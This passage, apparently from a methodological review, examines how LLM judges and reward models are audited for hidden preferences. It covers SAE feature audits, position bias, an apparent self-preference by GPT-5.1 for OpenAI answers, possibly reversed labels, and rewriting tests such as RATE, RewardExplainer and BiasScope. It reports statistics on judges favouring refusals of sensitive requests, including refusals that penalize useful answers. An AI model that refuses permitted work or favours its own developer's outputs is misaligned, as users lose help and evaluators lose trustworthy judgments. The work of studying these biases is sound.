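Controlling for length also makes results hard to interpret when a feature closely tracks length. The more detailed of two answers is seldom the shorter one, so few pairs in the data can separate the effect of detail from that of word count. On Reddit, a feature described as a "long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" has a Δ win-rate of +29, while one described as "detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" has −10. The two features may differ in ways that their descriptions miss, but neither figure shows clearly whether people want detail. In the conference version,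 Movva and colleagues treat the length control as optional and note that features resembling length emerge as preferences without it.

To estimate uncertainty, Wedgwood and colleagues resample the pairs with replacement 1,000 times and repeat the calculation each time. They report the 5th to 95th percentiles of the results as a 90% interval. An average feature in their data is active in about 3,500 pairs, which gives an interval of roughly ±3 points. A feature active in only 2% of pairs would have an interval of about ±7 points.

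These intervals aren't corrected for the number of features tested. There are 72 of them, one for each of the 18 described features in each of four sets of choices (three judges and the humans). If nobody had any preferences, about seven would still exclude zero by chance. Small effects on the list therefore need confirmation from new data, but effects of 20 or 30 points are far too large to have arisen this way.

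### What people preferred

Movva and colleagues measured human preferences in seven datasets. These are some of the larger effects, and a few smaller ones that matter for comparisons with judges:

| Dataset | Difference feature | Δ win-rate | Pairs where active |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
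| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't express opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Concrete, practical suggestions | +36 | 24% |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |
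| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

People in most of the datasets favoured direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, but their preferences on refusals differed between datasets. On LMArena, a refusal won only about 35% of the pairs in which the refusal feature was active. Annotators for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF preferred refusals to responses that helped with violence or crime. In PKU-SafeRLHF, which was built for safety training, fulfilling a harmful request lowered the win rate by 34 points.

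The reversal is real, but it may come partly from differences in the requests. The four LMArena examples that Movva and colleagues print all ask for fiction with sexual, fetishistic or macabre content, whereas the HH-RLHF feature concerns violent and illegal acts. Someone could consistently want a chatbot to write distasteful fiction but refuse to help with a crime.

"Refuses the request" is also too narrow a description of the LMArena feature. It is active in 16% of pairs, but a language model found explicit refusals in only 8.8%, so they can account for at most a little over half of the feature's active pairs. The rest may involve evasive answers or partial compliance, so the figure of −31 probably doesn't measure the effect of explicit refusals alone.

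LMArena voters' preference against refusals is strong enough to affect models trained on their votes. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the votes and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The model scored 8.9%, where guessing would score 25%. They then reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs with the largest refusal activations and retrained the model, and the score rose to 46.2%. Its other scores stayed within the original margin of error.

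Reversing those votes also changed the ranking of chatbots. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points in LMArena's Elo ratings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. An LLM judge that favours refusals could therefore rank the same chatbots quite differently from LMArena's users, even if it agreed with them about everything else.

Preferences about tone also reversed between datasets, so a judge could not agree with every group. Movva and colleagues compared 12 concepts across the datasets. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. LMArena's users strongly favoured an informal, expressive tone, but dislike of that tone was the largest effect in PRISM. Reddit users favoured answers that stressed harms and negative consequences, while Community Alignment's annotators did not.

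Sometimes people favour a middle course, which a single figure doesn't show. PRISM's participants disliked both answers that declined to express opinions (−14) and answers that asserted definite ones (−8), but they liked neutral discussions of religion (+9). Movva and colleagues infer that the participants wanted the chatbot to engage with contentious topics in a balanced way.

Annotators within a dataset also disagree. For Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues fitted a model that gives each annotator their own weight for a feature, drawn from a bell curve. The weight for prose instead of lists had a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42, from which they estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose. The weight for concrete suggestions had a mean of +0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so by the same calculation about 4% would prefer answers without them. An LLM judge that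 favours lists therefore agrees with the average annotator but disagrees with a sizeable minority.

Human ratings, too, depend on more than the qualities people say they value. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 ratings from PRISM, whose 1,396 participants had first said in a survey how much they valued seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity. Among answers to the same question, length, formatting and refusal language, none of which the survey mentioned, were at least as strongly associated with ratings as text measures of the seven qualities were.

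The text measures are crude, so the comparison probably understates how much people respond to the qualities being measured. Participants' stated priorities did match their ratings when the comparison used other people's impressions of each chatbot instead. Still, people favor some of the same surface features that researchers count as biases in judges, and a difference between human and judge preferences doesn't by itself show that the judge is wrong.

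### Agreement and position

The judges agreed with one another in about 82% of pairs (Cohen's kappa of about 0.64), but with the people whose choices they were meant to approximate in about 70% (kappa between 0.36 and 0.41).

Part of that difference is to be expected, because even a perfect model of average human preferences would often disagree with an individual.

All three judges also favoured the second answer. With so many pairs, even Gemini's small tilt (52.1%) is statistically significant, though it would matter little in practice. Claude's tilt (61.2%) would decide many close comparisons.

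Position bias makes a judge's other preferences look weaker. Because the order is random, verdicts that depend on position add nothing to a feature's Δ win-rate, but those pairs still count in the total. Suppose again that Claude picked the second answer automatically in 22% of pairs, and that its content preferences gave a feature a Δ win-rate of +20 in the rest. The feature's measured effect would be about +16. For GPT-5.1, with an automatic choice in 6% of pairs, it would be about +19, so the two judges could have the same content preferences and still differ by about three points on preferences this strong.

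Careless or random human choices have the same effect. If people chose at random in a quarter of pairs, a true Δ win-rate of +20 would appear as +15, and a judge with the same preference would seem to have a stronger one. A difference in sign between the judge's Δ win-rate and people's is therefore much better evidence of a different preference than a difference in size.

### Refusals, concreteness and empathy

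Wedgwood and colleagues report that the judges favoured refusals of sensitive requests more than people did, which they say confirms earlier research. The features behind this result contrast answers that fulfil a potentially sensitive request with answers that refuse it. The SAE revealed this known difference without anyone looking for it, which gives more reason to trust the new items on the list.

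The size of the gap depends on which people the judges are compared with. The judge study used LMArena and PRISM, where people penalised refusals, and Community Alignment, which had no feature about refusing. It did not include HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF, whose annotators preferred refusals of harmful requests. The gap might have been much smaller, or absent, if the study had compared the same judges with those annotators.

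Whether a preference for refusals is a bias depends on the request. A judge that favours refusing to help with violence is probably behaving as its developer intended. If it also favours refusing a medical question because the subject is sensitive, it will penalise useful answers. The word "potentially" in the feature's description covers both cases, so to separate them an auditor would have to sort the pairs by whether a refusal was appropriate and compute a Δ win-rate for each group.

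Two other findings concern answers about approaching new situations. The judges favoured concreteness over flexibility, and empathy over personal growth. Community Alignment shows how people respond to roughly similar qualities, although its features come from a separate SAE and match only loosely:

| Quality | Human Δ win-rate |
|---|---|
| Concrete, practical suggestions | +36 |
| Actionable steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 |
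| Answer depends on individual preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| Emotions, empathy and mental well-being | −5 |
| Growth, resilience and community support | −7 |

People evidently liked concreteness too, and were almost indifferent to flexibility. If the judges were biased here, they probably differed from people only in how strong their preferences were, and noise in the human choices could also produce that difference.

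The result for empathy is more likely to be a real difference, because Community Alignment's annotators slightly disliked both empathy and personal growth. But a contrast between two qualities can't show which one affected the judge. A judge that ignored empathy and penalized talk of personal growth would give the same result as one that rewarded empathy and ignored growth. To separate them, an auditor could label each quality on its own, then compare empathetic answers with answers that contain neither.

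For the nervous new employee, the two preferences favor different answers. The dry answer is more concrete, with a start time, route and bank details. The warm answer is more empathetic, since it tells the user that feeling nervous is natural, but it also recommends staying open to learning, which is closer to personal growth. A judge with both preferences could choose either answer, depending on which preference is stronger and how it weighed the advice about learning. Separate Δ win-rates can't show which answer it would choose, because each one averages over many pairs that differ in other ways.

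All of these results describe models that their developers have since replaced, and successors can behave differently. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5's verdicts hardly changed when Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, so Sonnet 4.5's strong position bias may not have carried over. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the feature audit on newer judges. The preferences for refusals, concreteness and empathy are therefore good hypotheses to test on a current judge, which may not have them.

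### GPT-5.1 and answers from OpenAI models

GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. At least in PRISM, whose data date from late 2023, older OpenAI models wrote those answers, not GPT-5.1 itself. The apparent self-preference would then be a preference for the developer's older models, perhaps because they share GPT-5.1's habits of style or have similar rules about what to refuse.

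The comparison must come from PRISM and LMArena, because a single model wrote all the answers in Community Alignment. People penalised refusals heavily in both PRISM and LMArena. If OpenAI's models refused more often than their competitors, people would have marked them down for it and GPT-5.1 would not have. This would produce such a gap even if GPT-5.1 did not favour its own developer.

Wedgwood and colleagues offer some evidence for this explanation. A feature for harmful requests was active in about 25% of the discordant pairs, in which GPT-5.1 and the human annotator chose differently. The average feature is active in 12.5% of pairs, so this looks like twice the expected rate.

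But how often a feature is active varies widely, from 1% to 45% of pairs in the separate SAE that Movva and colleagues trained on LMArena. A feature for refusing the request was active in 16% of LMArena pairs, and in PRISM, a feature contrasting informative answers with refusals was active in 23%. If the harmful-request feature is normally active in 23% of pairs, a rate of 25% among disagreements is unremarkable. The 25% should be compared with the same feature's rate in pairs where GPT-5.1 and the annotator agreed, counting only pairs with one answer from OpenAI and one from another company.

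Even a higher rate wouldn't show how much of the 12-point gap the feature accounts for. Suppose GPT-5.1 and people agree on 70% of these pairs. Then GPT-5.1 alone chose the OpenAI answer in 21% of pairs and the person alone chose it in 9%, since 21 + 9 = 30 and 21 − 9 = 12. If the feature is active in a quarter of both groups, pairs with the feature contribute 5.25 − 2.25 = 3 points to the gap. If it is active in a quarter of the first group and none of the second, they contribute 5.25 points. In both cases, most of the gap comes from pairs in which the feature detects no harmful request.

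The sign of the activation also matters. A feature for harmful requests can be active because the OpenAI answer was a refusal or because the competing answer was, and only the first case supports the explanation.

Another test would compare GPT-5.1 with the other two judges. If Claude and Gemini also chose OpenAI answers about 12 points more often than people did, the gap would reflect a preference shared by all three judges. If they chose those answers about as often as people did, favouritism towards OpenAI's models would be more plausible. Ansari and colleagues used other judges as the reference in this way to measure self-preference on clinical questions.

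### Legal and academic advice on Reddit

Wedgwood and colleagues also applied their method to questions from two Reddit forums, one for academic advice and one for legal advice. The human choices come from users' votes on the comments. They report that the judges favoured detail and formality in academic advice, and disfavoured legal advice that promotes active steps "like calling police and filing lawsuits".

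On these data, the judges chose the same comment as Reddit users in only about 30% of pairs. A judge whose preferences were unrelated to the users' would agree with them half the time. Chance can't explain the gap, because even with only 100 pairs, 30% would be about four standard errors below one half. Either the judges' preferences are strongly opposed to the users', or someone reversed the labels.

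Reversed labels are the more likely explanation. Flipping them back would turn 30% agreement into 70%, almost exactly the rate on the main dataset. The mistake would also be easy to make, because researchers code the labels differently. Movva and colleagues use 1 when answer A wins and 0 when answer B wins. Wedgwood and colleagues number the answers 0 and 1 and use 1 when answer 1 wins, but their grading instructions present answer 0 as text A, so 1 means text B wins. Copying labels from the first scheme into the second without converting them would reverse every choice.

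Movva and colleagues' Reddit results make a true reversal less plausible. In their data, voters favoured concise, direct advice (+31) and substantive, relevant information (+8), and disfavoured brief replies with no substance (−12). Judges that usually disagreed with these voters would have to prefer irrelevant or empty comments, which would be strange for models that agree with people 70% of the time elsewhere.

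This evidence isn't conclusive, because Movva and colleagues pooled many forums, with at most 1,000 pairs from each, and users of the legal and academic forums may vote differently from the rest. They also kept only pairs with a clear winner. Without such a filter, the votes would be noisier, but noise can only move agreement towards 50%, not below it.

The ICLR abstract reports both findings but not the low agreement. Someone with the data could check the labels in a few minutes by taking a few dozen pairs and seeing whether the comment marked as preferred has more upvotes.

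If the human labels are reversed, the findings about the judges' preferences are still valid, since the judges' Δ win-rates don't use the human choices. But the comparison with people would change, because the human Δ win-rates would switch sign. Suppose the study gave formality a Δ win-rate of +15 for a judge and −10 for people, a gap of 25 points. With the labels corrected, people would be at +10, and the gap would shrink to 5.

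It is less likely that the judges' verdicts are reversed, rather than the human labels. If they were, the judges' measured preferences would have the wrong sign, and the judges would actually favour calling the police and filing lawsuits. Agreement among the judges couldn't reveal this, because a mistake in shared code would reverse all three. But the same judging procedure gave normal agreement on the main dataset, while the human labels came from a new source.

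Some difference over formality may remain after the labels are corrected, because Reddit users in the pooled data slightly favoured informal language (+7) and anecdotes or encouragement in place of practical guidance (+10). The finding on legal advice has no such support, because none of the features from the pooled data concerns police or lawsuits. Even with correct labels, its meaning would be uncertain, because the SAE receives only the answers and not the questions. Calling the police may be good advice after a burglary but bad advice about a neighbour's hedge.

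## Whether a feature causes the choice

A Δ win-rate of +10 for reassurance means that the more reassuring answer wins more often. But adding reassurance to an answer might not make the judge more likely to choose it, because reassuring answers may have other qualities that the judge rewards. Movva and colleagues say the same of human annotators, whose choices correlate with the features but may have other causes. They add that a model trained on those choices can learn a feature whether or not the feature caused them.

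Random assignment would show whether a feature causes the choice. In one experiment that Carlson reanalyses, a random half of the participants in a writing task received access to a language model, so any consistent difference between the two groups' texts is an effect of that access. In a judge audit, nobody assigns warmth or refusals to the answers at random. Wedgwood and colleagues randomised only the order of the two answers, so the preference for the second answer is the only pattern in their data that is clearly causal.

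### Answers about sustainability

On Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability had a Δ win-rate of −34, so they won only about a third of the pairs in which the feature was active. Movva and colleagues doubt that the annotators didn't care about the environment, because 75% of them identified as centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions, such as one from a user who wanted an outfit for a formal event.

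The figure on politics is weak evidence because it groups centrists with the left, but the examples are more persuasive. A systematic check would be to sort all the pairs by whether the user could have wanted environmental advice, then compute a Δ win-rate for each group.

Even if irrelevance is the explanation, the passages on sustainability may have caused some of the losses, because an answer might have done better without them. But it would be a mistake to assume the same of other questions. To test whether annotators dislike the subject or just dislike digressions, researchers could replace the passage on sustainability with an equally irrelevant one on luxury brands and show the edited answer to new annotators. If it did no better, the problem was probably the digression rather than the subject.

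A reward model trained on these choices could make that mistake and score environmental advice lower even when users ask for it. Movva and colleagues see a similar risk in HH-RLHF, where answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a Δ win-rate of −14. The annotators may have wanted a helpful answer wherever one was possible, but a model could learn from their choices never to express uncertainty.

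### Other explanations for a preference axis

A confounder is something that affects the judge's choice and tends to accompany a feature without being part of it. Length is the only confounder that both audits adjust for, and the adjustment is imperfect because the regression assumes that every extra word changes the log-odds of winning (the sum inside σ) by the same amount. If a judge rewards the first hundred extra words much more than the next hundred, a feature's weight can still include part of the effect of length.

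Topic has a less direct influence, because both answers in a pair respond to the same question. But it affects which differences between the answers occur together. On career questions, for example, the more reassuring answer may usually be the one that omits a deadline.

The model that wrote the answer can also create a spurious preference axis. Suppose every pair has one answer from model P, which is accurate, and one from model Q, which makes mistakes. The judge ignores warmth and chooses P's answer in 70% of pairs. P's answer is warmer in 80% of pairs. The warmer answer then wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of the time, which gives warmth a Δ win-rate of +24 even though it has no effect on the judge's choice.

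This can't happen in Community Alignment, because one model wrote every answer. But that model was instructed to express diverse values, so an answer that mentions sustainability may differ from the competing answer in its whole outlook.

Finally, a single feature can combine several qualities. Wedgwood and colleagues found one that contrasts concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes with flexibility and accepting uncertainty. In their pooled data, all three judges favoured the first set of qualities and people favoured the second, a sharper contrast than the Community Alignment results suggest. A dislike of hedging alone could produce the judges' result.

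### Adjusting for known covariates

A covariate is a recorded property of the data, such as a text's topic or author. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, add covariates to HypotheSAEs, the method that uses SAE features to explain an outcome. They cite Taddy's finding that mentions of national parks predict an American politician's party. This happens because public land is unevenly distributed among the states, not because parks are a partisan subject.

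Their first method lets a feature's effect depend on the covariate. For one feature z and one covariate c, which is either 0 or 1, the log-odds of the outcome are

α + βz + δc + γzc.

The feature's effect is β when c = 0 and β + γ when c = 1. If a judge favors jokes in casual conversations (c = 0) and penalizes them equally in serious ones (c = 1), with β = 0.5 and γ = −1, the effects are +0.5 and −0.5 and no longer cancel out. Lasso then selects features with a large β or γ.

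The second method, demeaning, compares texts only within a stratum, a group of texts with the same covariate values. It subtracts the stratum's average from each activation and each outcome. In the example with models P and Q, one stratum contains the pairs in which P's answer comes first. The judge chooses the first answer in 70% of these pairs whether or not it is the warmer one, so warmth does not predict the judge's choice within this stratum. The method also gives more weight to texts from rare strata, which would otherwise have little influence on the selection.

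Xu and colleagues tested both methods on summaries of bills from the US Congress. They built pairs of collections with known differences, such as health bills about mental health in one and about the drug industry in the other. In some tests the topics of interest were rare, and in others the differences switched direction after 2011. GPT-4.1 scored each recovered difference 1 if it was the same as the true one, 0.5 if it was related and 0 if it was distinct. These are averages over ten runs:

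| Method | Topics equally common | Target topics rare | Direction reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lasso | 0.557 | 0.393 | 0.484 |
| Demeaning and reweighting | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.448 |
| Feature–covariate interactions | 0.407 | 0.357 | 0.600 |
| Description from ideal examples | 0.750 | 0.723 | 0.716 |

Each method helped with one problem and did slightly worse than ordinary Lasso on the other, so a researcher has to guess in advance whether an effect might reverse. A language model that was shown sample texts with their covariate labels and asked for differences never scored above 0.33.

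There is less evidence from real data. Experts on congressional speeches and mathematics lessons rated the hypotheses that only one method had found. Those from demeaning and reweighting averaged 3.10 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.50 for those from ordinary Lasso. But the averages cover only five hypotheses per method, with two experts for each dataset.

In a judge audit, the covariates could include the source dataset, the models that wrote the answers, and whether the request was sensitive. But dividing the data too finely leaves little in each stratum. PRISM's 21 models can form 210 pairings, many of which would have few answer pairs. Adjustment can also remove part of the effect being measured. For example, refusals are usually short, so holding length fixed removes part of the effect of refusing.

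Xu and colleagues warn that their methods can't identify which covariates matter, correct for omitted ones or turn a hypothesis into a causal claim. Studies of LLM judges are especially likely to omit factual accuracy, because text embeddings represent it poorly and few preference datasets record it.

### Rewriting the answers

In a stronger test, the auditor has a language model change one attribute of an answer and leave everything else as it was, then submits both versions to the judge. Anyone can run an LLM judge again, while human annotators may no longer be available to judge the edited answers. The test also doesn't require access to the judge's internal activations.

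*Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive--Unlabeled Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a judge first chose the answer that people preferred, then switched to the other answer after a slight edit that preserved that other answer's content. Measuring the effect of an attribute requires averaging over many such edits.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define this average for reward models as

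ATE = E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))].

ATE stands for average treatment effect, R is the reward, and x is the question. The answers y(1) and y(0) are identical except that y(1) has the attribute and y(0) does not. E is the average over questions and answers. The definition extends to judges that compare two answers.

Language models seldom change only one thing when they rewrite a text. Reber and colleagues showed this with an attribute that should be irrelevant, whether a film review starts with a vowel. One review started with a vowel, contained many typos and received a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

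The researchers solve this by rewriting the rewrite. GPT-4o restored the initial vowel, the typos stayed corrected, and the reward was again −5.6. The difference in reward between the first and second rewrites is therefore zero, which is the correct estimate. As the researchers added typos to a larger share of the words in reviews starting with a vowel, this estimate stayed near zero, while the estimates from a single rewrite and from the unedited reviews became increasingly wrong.

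The correction assumes that the rewriter is equally likely to make unintended changes whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and that the effect of these changes on the reward simply adds to the attribute's own effect. Typo corrections plausibly meet the first assumption. Changes in length may not when the attribute is reassurance, because adding reassurance usually lengthens an answer and removing it shortens one, so the difference in length remains after the second rewrite.

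For real reward models, comparing unedited answers gave much larger estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' apparent length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing unedited answers. Preference axes also come from unedited answers, so they could be exaggerated in the same way, although the audits at least adjust for word count. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so cost is a small obstacle to double rewriting.

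### Testing explanations in both directions

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses rewriting to filter explanations of a reward model's scores. A language model, the explainer, reads a question and two scored answers and proposes behaviours that might explain the difference in score, such as answering directly before giving context. Another model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. Further training then makes the explainer more likely to propose explanations like those that passed.

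For FsfairX, one of three reward models in the study, these are the success rates on 300 new pairs with three explanations each:

| Source of the explanations | Adding raises the score (%) | Removing lowers the score (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 27.44 | 28.33 | 21.05 |
| GPT-4o | 45.64 | 43.51 | 35.57 |
| RewardExplainer (based on Qwen3-4B) | 65.33 | 58.55 | 48.44 |

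Nearly two thirds of GPT-4o's explanations failed, even though it had read both answers. A plausible description of how two answers differ is evidently a poor guide to what affected the score.

Passing is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because even a tiny change in the right direction counts. If the two scores moved independently and at random, about a quarter of explanations would pass. The paper doesn't report how often random edits pass, which would give a better estimate of the pass rate expected by chance.

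Some of the edits changed more than the named behaviour. Two language models rated the edits to 50 pairs above 9 out of 10 on average for making only the intended change, but one of those models had written the edits. In a published example, the question is why cattle can fly, and the original answer rambles and suggests that cattle have wings. To make the answer more direct, the editor added a statement that cattle cannot fly, which also made it more accurate. The score rose from 0.297 to 3.031.

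To find possible biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs. They kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human choice, though one such disagreement is weak evidence of bias. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the remaining explanations, which left six for RM-Mistral-7B, another of the reward models: padding, polished language, repeating the user's context, broadening the scope, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty.

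The researchers then added these behaviours to answers that people had rejected and trained the reward model to keep scoring the altered answers below the preferred ones. Its score on JudgeBiasBench rose from 69.04 to 74.54, while training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it only to 70.10. The six behaviours therefore seem to capture something that affects this model's scores.

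He et al. tested reward models, not LLM judges, and used no SAE. Their test could still be used to check a list of preference axes from an SAE audit. Wedgwood et al. report no rewriting test for any of their 18 described features, so the content preferences they found remain associations.

### Reversing the votes against refusals

Movva and colleagues changed the labels rather than the answers, reversing LMArena votes on pairs with large refusal activations. Their reward model's safety score rose as they reversed more votes, from 8.9% with none reversed to 46.2% with 1,000. In the recalculated ratings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Llama 4 Maverick fell five places.

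The rise in the safety score is good evidence that the refusal feature can be used to find votes that make a reward model unsafe. The annotators may have wanted the forbidden content, resented being refused or disliked a preachy tone. Reversing their votes trains the reward model to favour refusals in all three cases, so the experiment can't show why they voted as they did.

It also doesn't show whether the task needs an SAE. A useful comparison would be to reverse the votes on 1,000 pairs that a language model picked by looking for refusals directly. The changes in the ratings are less surprising, because each reversed vote takes a win from one model and gives it to another. They measure how much the ranking depends on these votes but can't show which ranking is better.

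### One feature from association to test

Suppose an audit gives reassurance a Δ win-rate of +10 with length held constant. The auditor has a language model label every pair for reassurance directly, then adds the answering models and question type to the regression. The Δ win-rate falls to +8.

The rewriting test can start from the dry answer to the nervous new employee. The auditor adds "Feeling nervous is natural." to one copy and "You start on Monday." to another. Both additions have four words, but only the first is reassuring. The judge compares each copy with the warm answer, which appears in the same position both times. The auditor repeats this for 500 questions, choosing the position at random for each question.

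If the two copies receive different verdicts on 50 questions, and the reassuring copy wins on 35 and the neutral copy on 15, then reassurance raises the win rate by (35 − 15)/500 = 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 7. Random changes in verdict should favour each copy equally often, so they cancel out on average.

The +8 describes a full reversal of which answer is more reassuring. The edit at most brings the dry answer level with the warm one, about half of that change, so the 4 points agree well with the +8. A result near zero would have suggested that the association came from something missing from the regression.

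The auditor should also check the edits. Embedding both copies and running the SAE on the difference between the embeddings would show whether the edit changed the reassurance feature and whether it changed any others. Someone who doesn't know the hypothesis could check that the practical advice is intact.

Removing reassurance from the warm answer is harder because it contains little else, but other reassuring answers include enough practical advice to still work as answers without it. The effect of removing reassurance may differ from the effect of adding it, since a judge could penalise coldness more than it rewards extra kindness. Repeating the edits on answers to users who sound calm would show whether the judge favours reassurance only when someone seems to need it.

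## Other ways to find a judge's unlisted preferences

A rewriting test needs a candidate preference, and SAEs on text embeddings are only one source of candidates. A language model can also propose them after reading the answers or the judge's explanations. If the judge's weights are public, researchers can also examine its internal computations.

### Biases proposed by a language model

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, use one language model, the teacher, to find biases in another, the judge. They start with a library of seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and with pairs from RewardBench in which one answer is known to be better. Each round has six steps:

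1. For each pair, the teacher rewrites the worse answer to show a randomly chosen bias from the library, keeping the answer's substance.
2. The judge picks an answer and explains its choice.
3. Where the judge picked the worse answer, it has to explain its mistaken reasoning in more depth, which tends to produce further mistakes.
4. The teacher reads these explanations and names the biases behind them.
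5. The teacher merges similar biases and drops those already in the library.
6. For each remaining candidate, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench, whose pairs have objectively correct labels. If the judge now makes more errors than on the original pairs, the candidate joins the library.

The rounds stop when no new biases pass, or after four.

This procedure found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open-weight judges. These included preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that match a source text exactly. The rewrites raised the error rate on JudgeBench by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate rose the most, from 41.7% to 52.5%.

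BiasScope's test is stronger than a correlation because it changes the answer and runs the judge again, as RewardExplainer does for reward models. But it counts any rise in errors as a bias, however small. If a neutral rewrite changed a quarter of the verdicts on 620 pairs, and each change was equally likely to correct or introduce an error, the error rate would still rise about half the time, by an average of 1.6 points when it did. Chance can't explain an average rise of 6.9 points, but it could explain some of the 48 biases.

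Length may also account for much of the effect. On RewardBench, the rewrites raised Llama's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but cutting the rewritten answers back to their original length brought it down to 27.9%. The figures for Mistral-7B were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%. After the cut, only 3.0 of the 21.5 added points remained for Llama and 1.4 of 20.0 for Mistral, though Lai and colleagues take this remaining rise as evidence that length isn't the main factor. Cutting an answer short also removes whatever the teacher added near the end, so this test can't show exactly how much of the rise is due to length.

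The list of biases depends heavily on the teacher. For the same Llama judge, the list had 29 biases with Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher, 19 with GPT-OSS-120B and 9 with GPT-OSS-20B. A bias that the teacher never proposes can't be tested, so a short list may reflect a weak teacher rather than a fair judge.

Lai and colleagues also built a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, from ten of the biases they found in the smallest judge. They made ten biased versions of each JudgeBench pair and kept those that Qwen3-32B misjudged whichever response came first. After human checks, 1,178 pairs remained. Five stronger models' error rates averaged 25.9 points higher than on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o was wrong 74.7% of the time. Biases found in a small model can therefore affect larger ones too. But the error rates overstate how often these biases cause mistakes in ordinary use, because the benchmark contains only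 pairs that one strong model had already misjudged.

BiasScope and the SAE audits cover different questions. BiasScope's final test needs questions with a correct answer, while Wedgwood and colleagues removed those questions. BiasScope could show that a judge accepts a wrong calculation when it comes with reassurance, but it isn't designed to show that the judge prefers reassurance to a checklist when a nervous new employee asks for advice.

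Inverse Constitutional AI, which Findeis and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from choices made by either people or a judge and needs no correct answers. A language model reads pairs of answers with the chosen one marked and proposes principles that would explain the choices, such as "select the more concise answer". The method groups similar principles, has a model apply each one to the pairs, and keeps those that best reproduce the choices.

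Movva and colleagues, who developed WIMHF, compared it with this method on human preference data and found that WIMHF produced over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences. Developers usually know best how to make their own method work, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The count is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, because two overlapping features count as two preferences.

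### Stated reasons as data

A judge's explanations can also be analysed statistically. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) asks a language model how two texts differ and which is stronger on each quality it mentions. Another call to a language model groups different wordings of the same quality to make a shared list. A statistical model then estimates each text's score on each quality.

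Let Δₖ be the first text's score on quality k minus the second's. The model assumes that

Pr(quality k is mentioned) = σ(log(2 cosh Δₖ) + γₖ)

Pr(first text is called stronger, if k is mentioned) = σ(Δₖ + β).

The term log(2 cosh Δₖ) is a smooth version of the absolute difference, so a large gap in either direction makes a mention more likely. The constant γₖ accounts for qualities that the language model mentions habitually, and β accounts for a preference for the first or second text. If the model doesn't mention a quality, that too is evidence, since it suggests the two texts are similar on it.

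Arnaudo and colleagues tested this on 200 artificial cover letters that differed in 16 known, relevant ways, such as years of experience. Their statistical method recovered all 16, while GPT-5.4 recovered 13 when it read all the letters at once and proposed the features directly. The statistical method cost $3.45 and the direct one $0.26.

An appendix adapts the method to audit a judge's own decisions. The judge first says which of two essays is better overall, then lists the qualities on which the winner is ahead. The model becomes

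Pr(first essay wins) = σ(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K + β)

Pr(quality k is cited) = σ(±Δₖ + γₖ),

with a plus sign if the first essay won and a minus sign if the second did. Each essay's total score is therefore a sum of scores on named qualities. If the essays' scores on one quality are widely spread, that quality has a large influence on the verdicts, according to the model.

Arnaudo and colleagues applied this to one small model from each of four developers: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each judge made 2,000 comparisons among 100 essays by English learners and another 2,000 among 100 persuasive essays. On the persuasive essays, control of the thesis had almost the same influence on all four judges, with spreads of 0.94 to 1.01. The spreads for sentence-level control varied much more, from 0.82 to 2.11. The total scores correlated with human grades at 0.89–0.92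 for the learners' essays and 0.77–0.86 for the persuasive ones. Position bias varied by judge and collection. The largest β was 2.6 in absolute value, which means one position would win 93% of comparisons between equally good essays.

These scores reflect the reasons a judge gives for its verdicts, which may differ from what produced them. In the first formula, the chance of winning depends only on the total, so the citations alone determine how that total is divided among the qualities. If a judge rewards length but cites "development of ideas" whenever the longer essay wins, the model will attribute those wins to development. The instructions make this more likely by telling the judge not to treat length, topic or the writer's opinion as differences in quality. The audit therefore can't identify a bias towards any of them.

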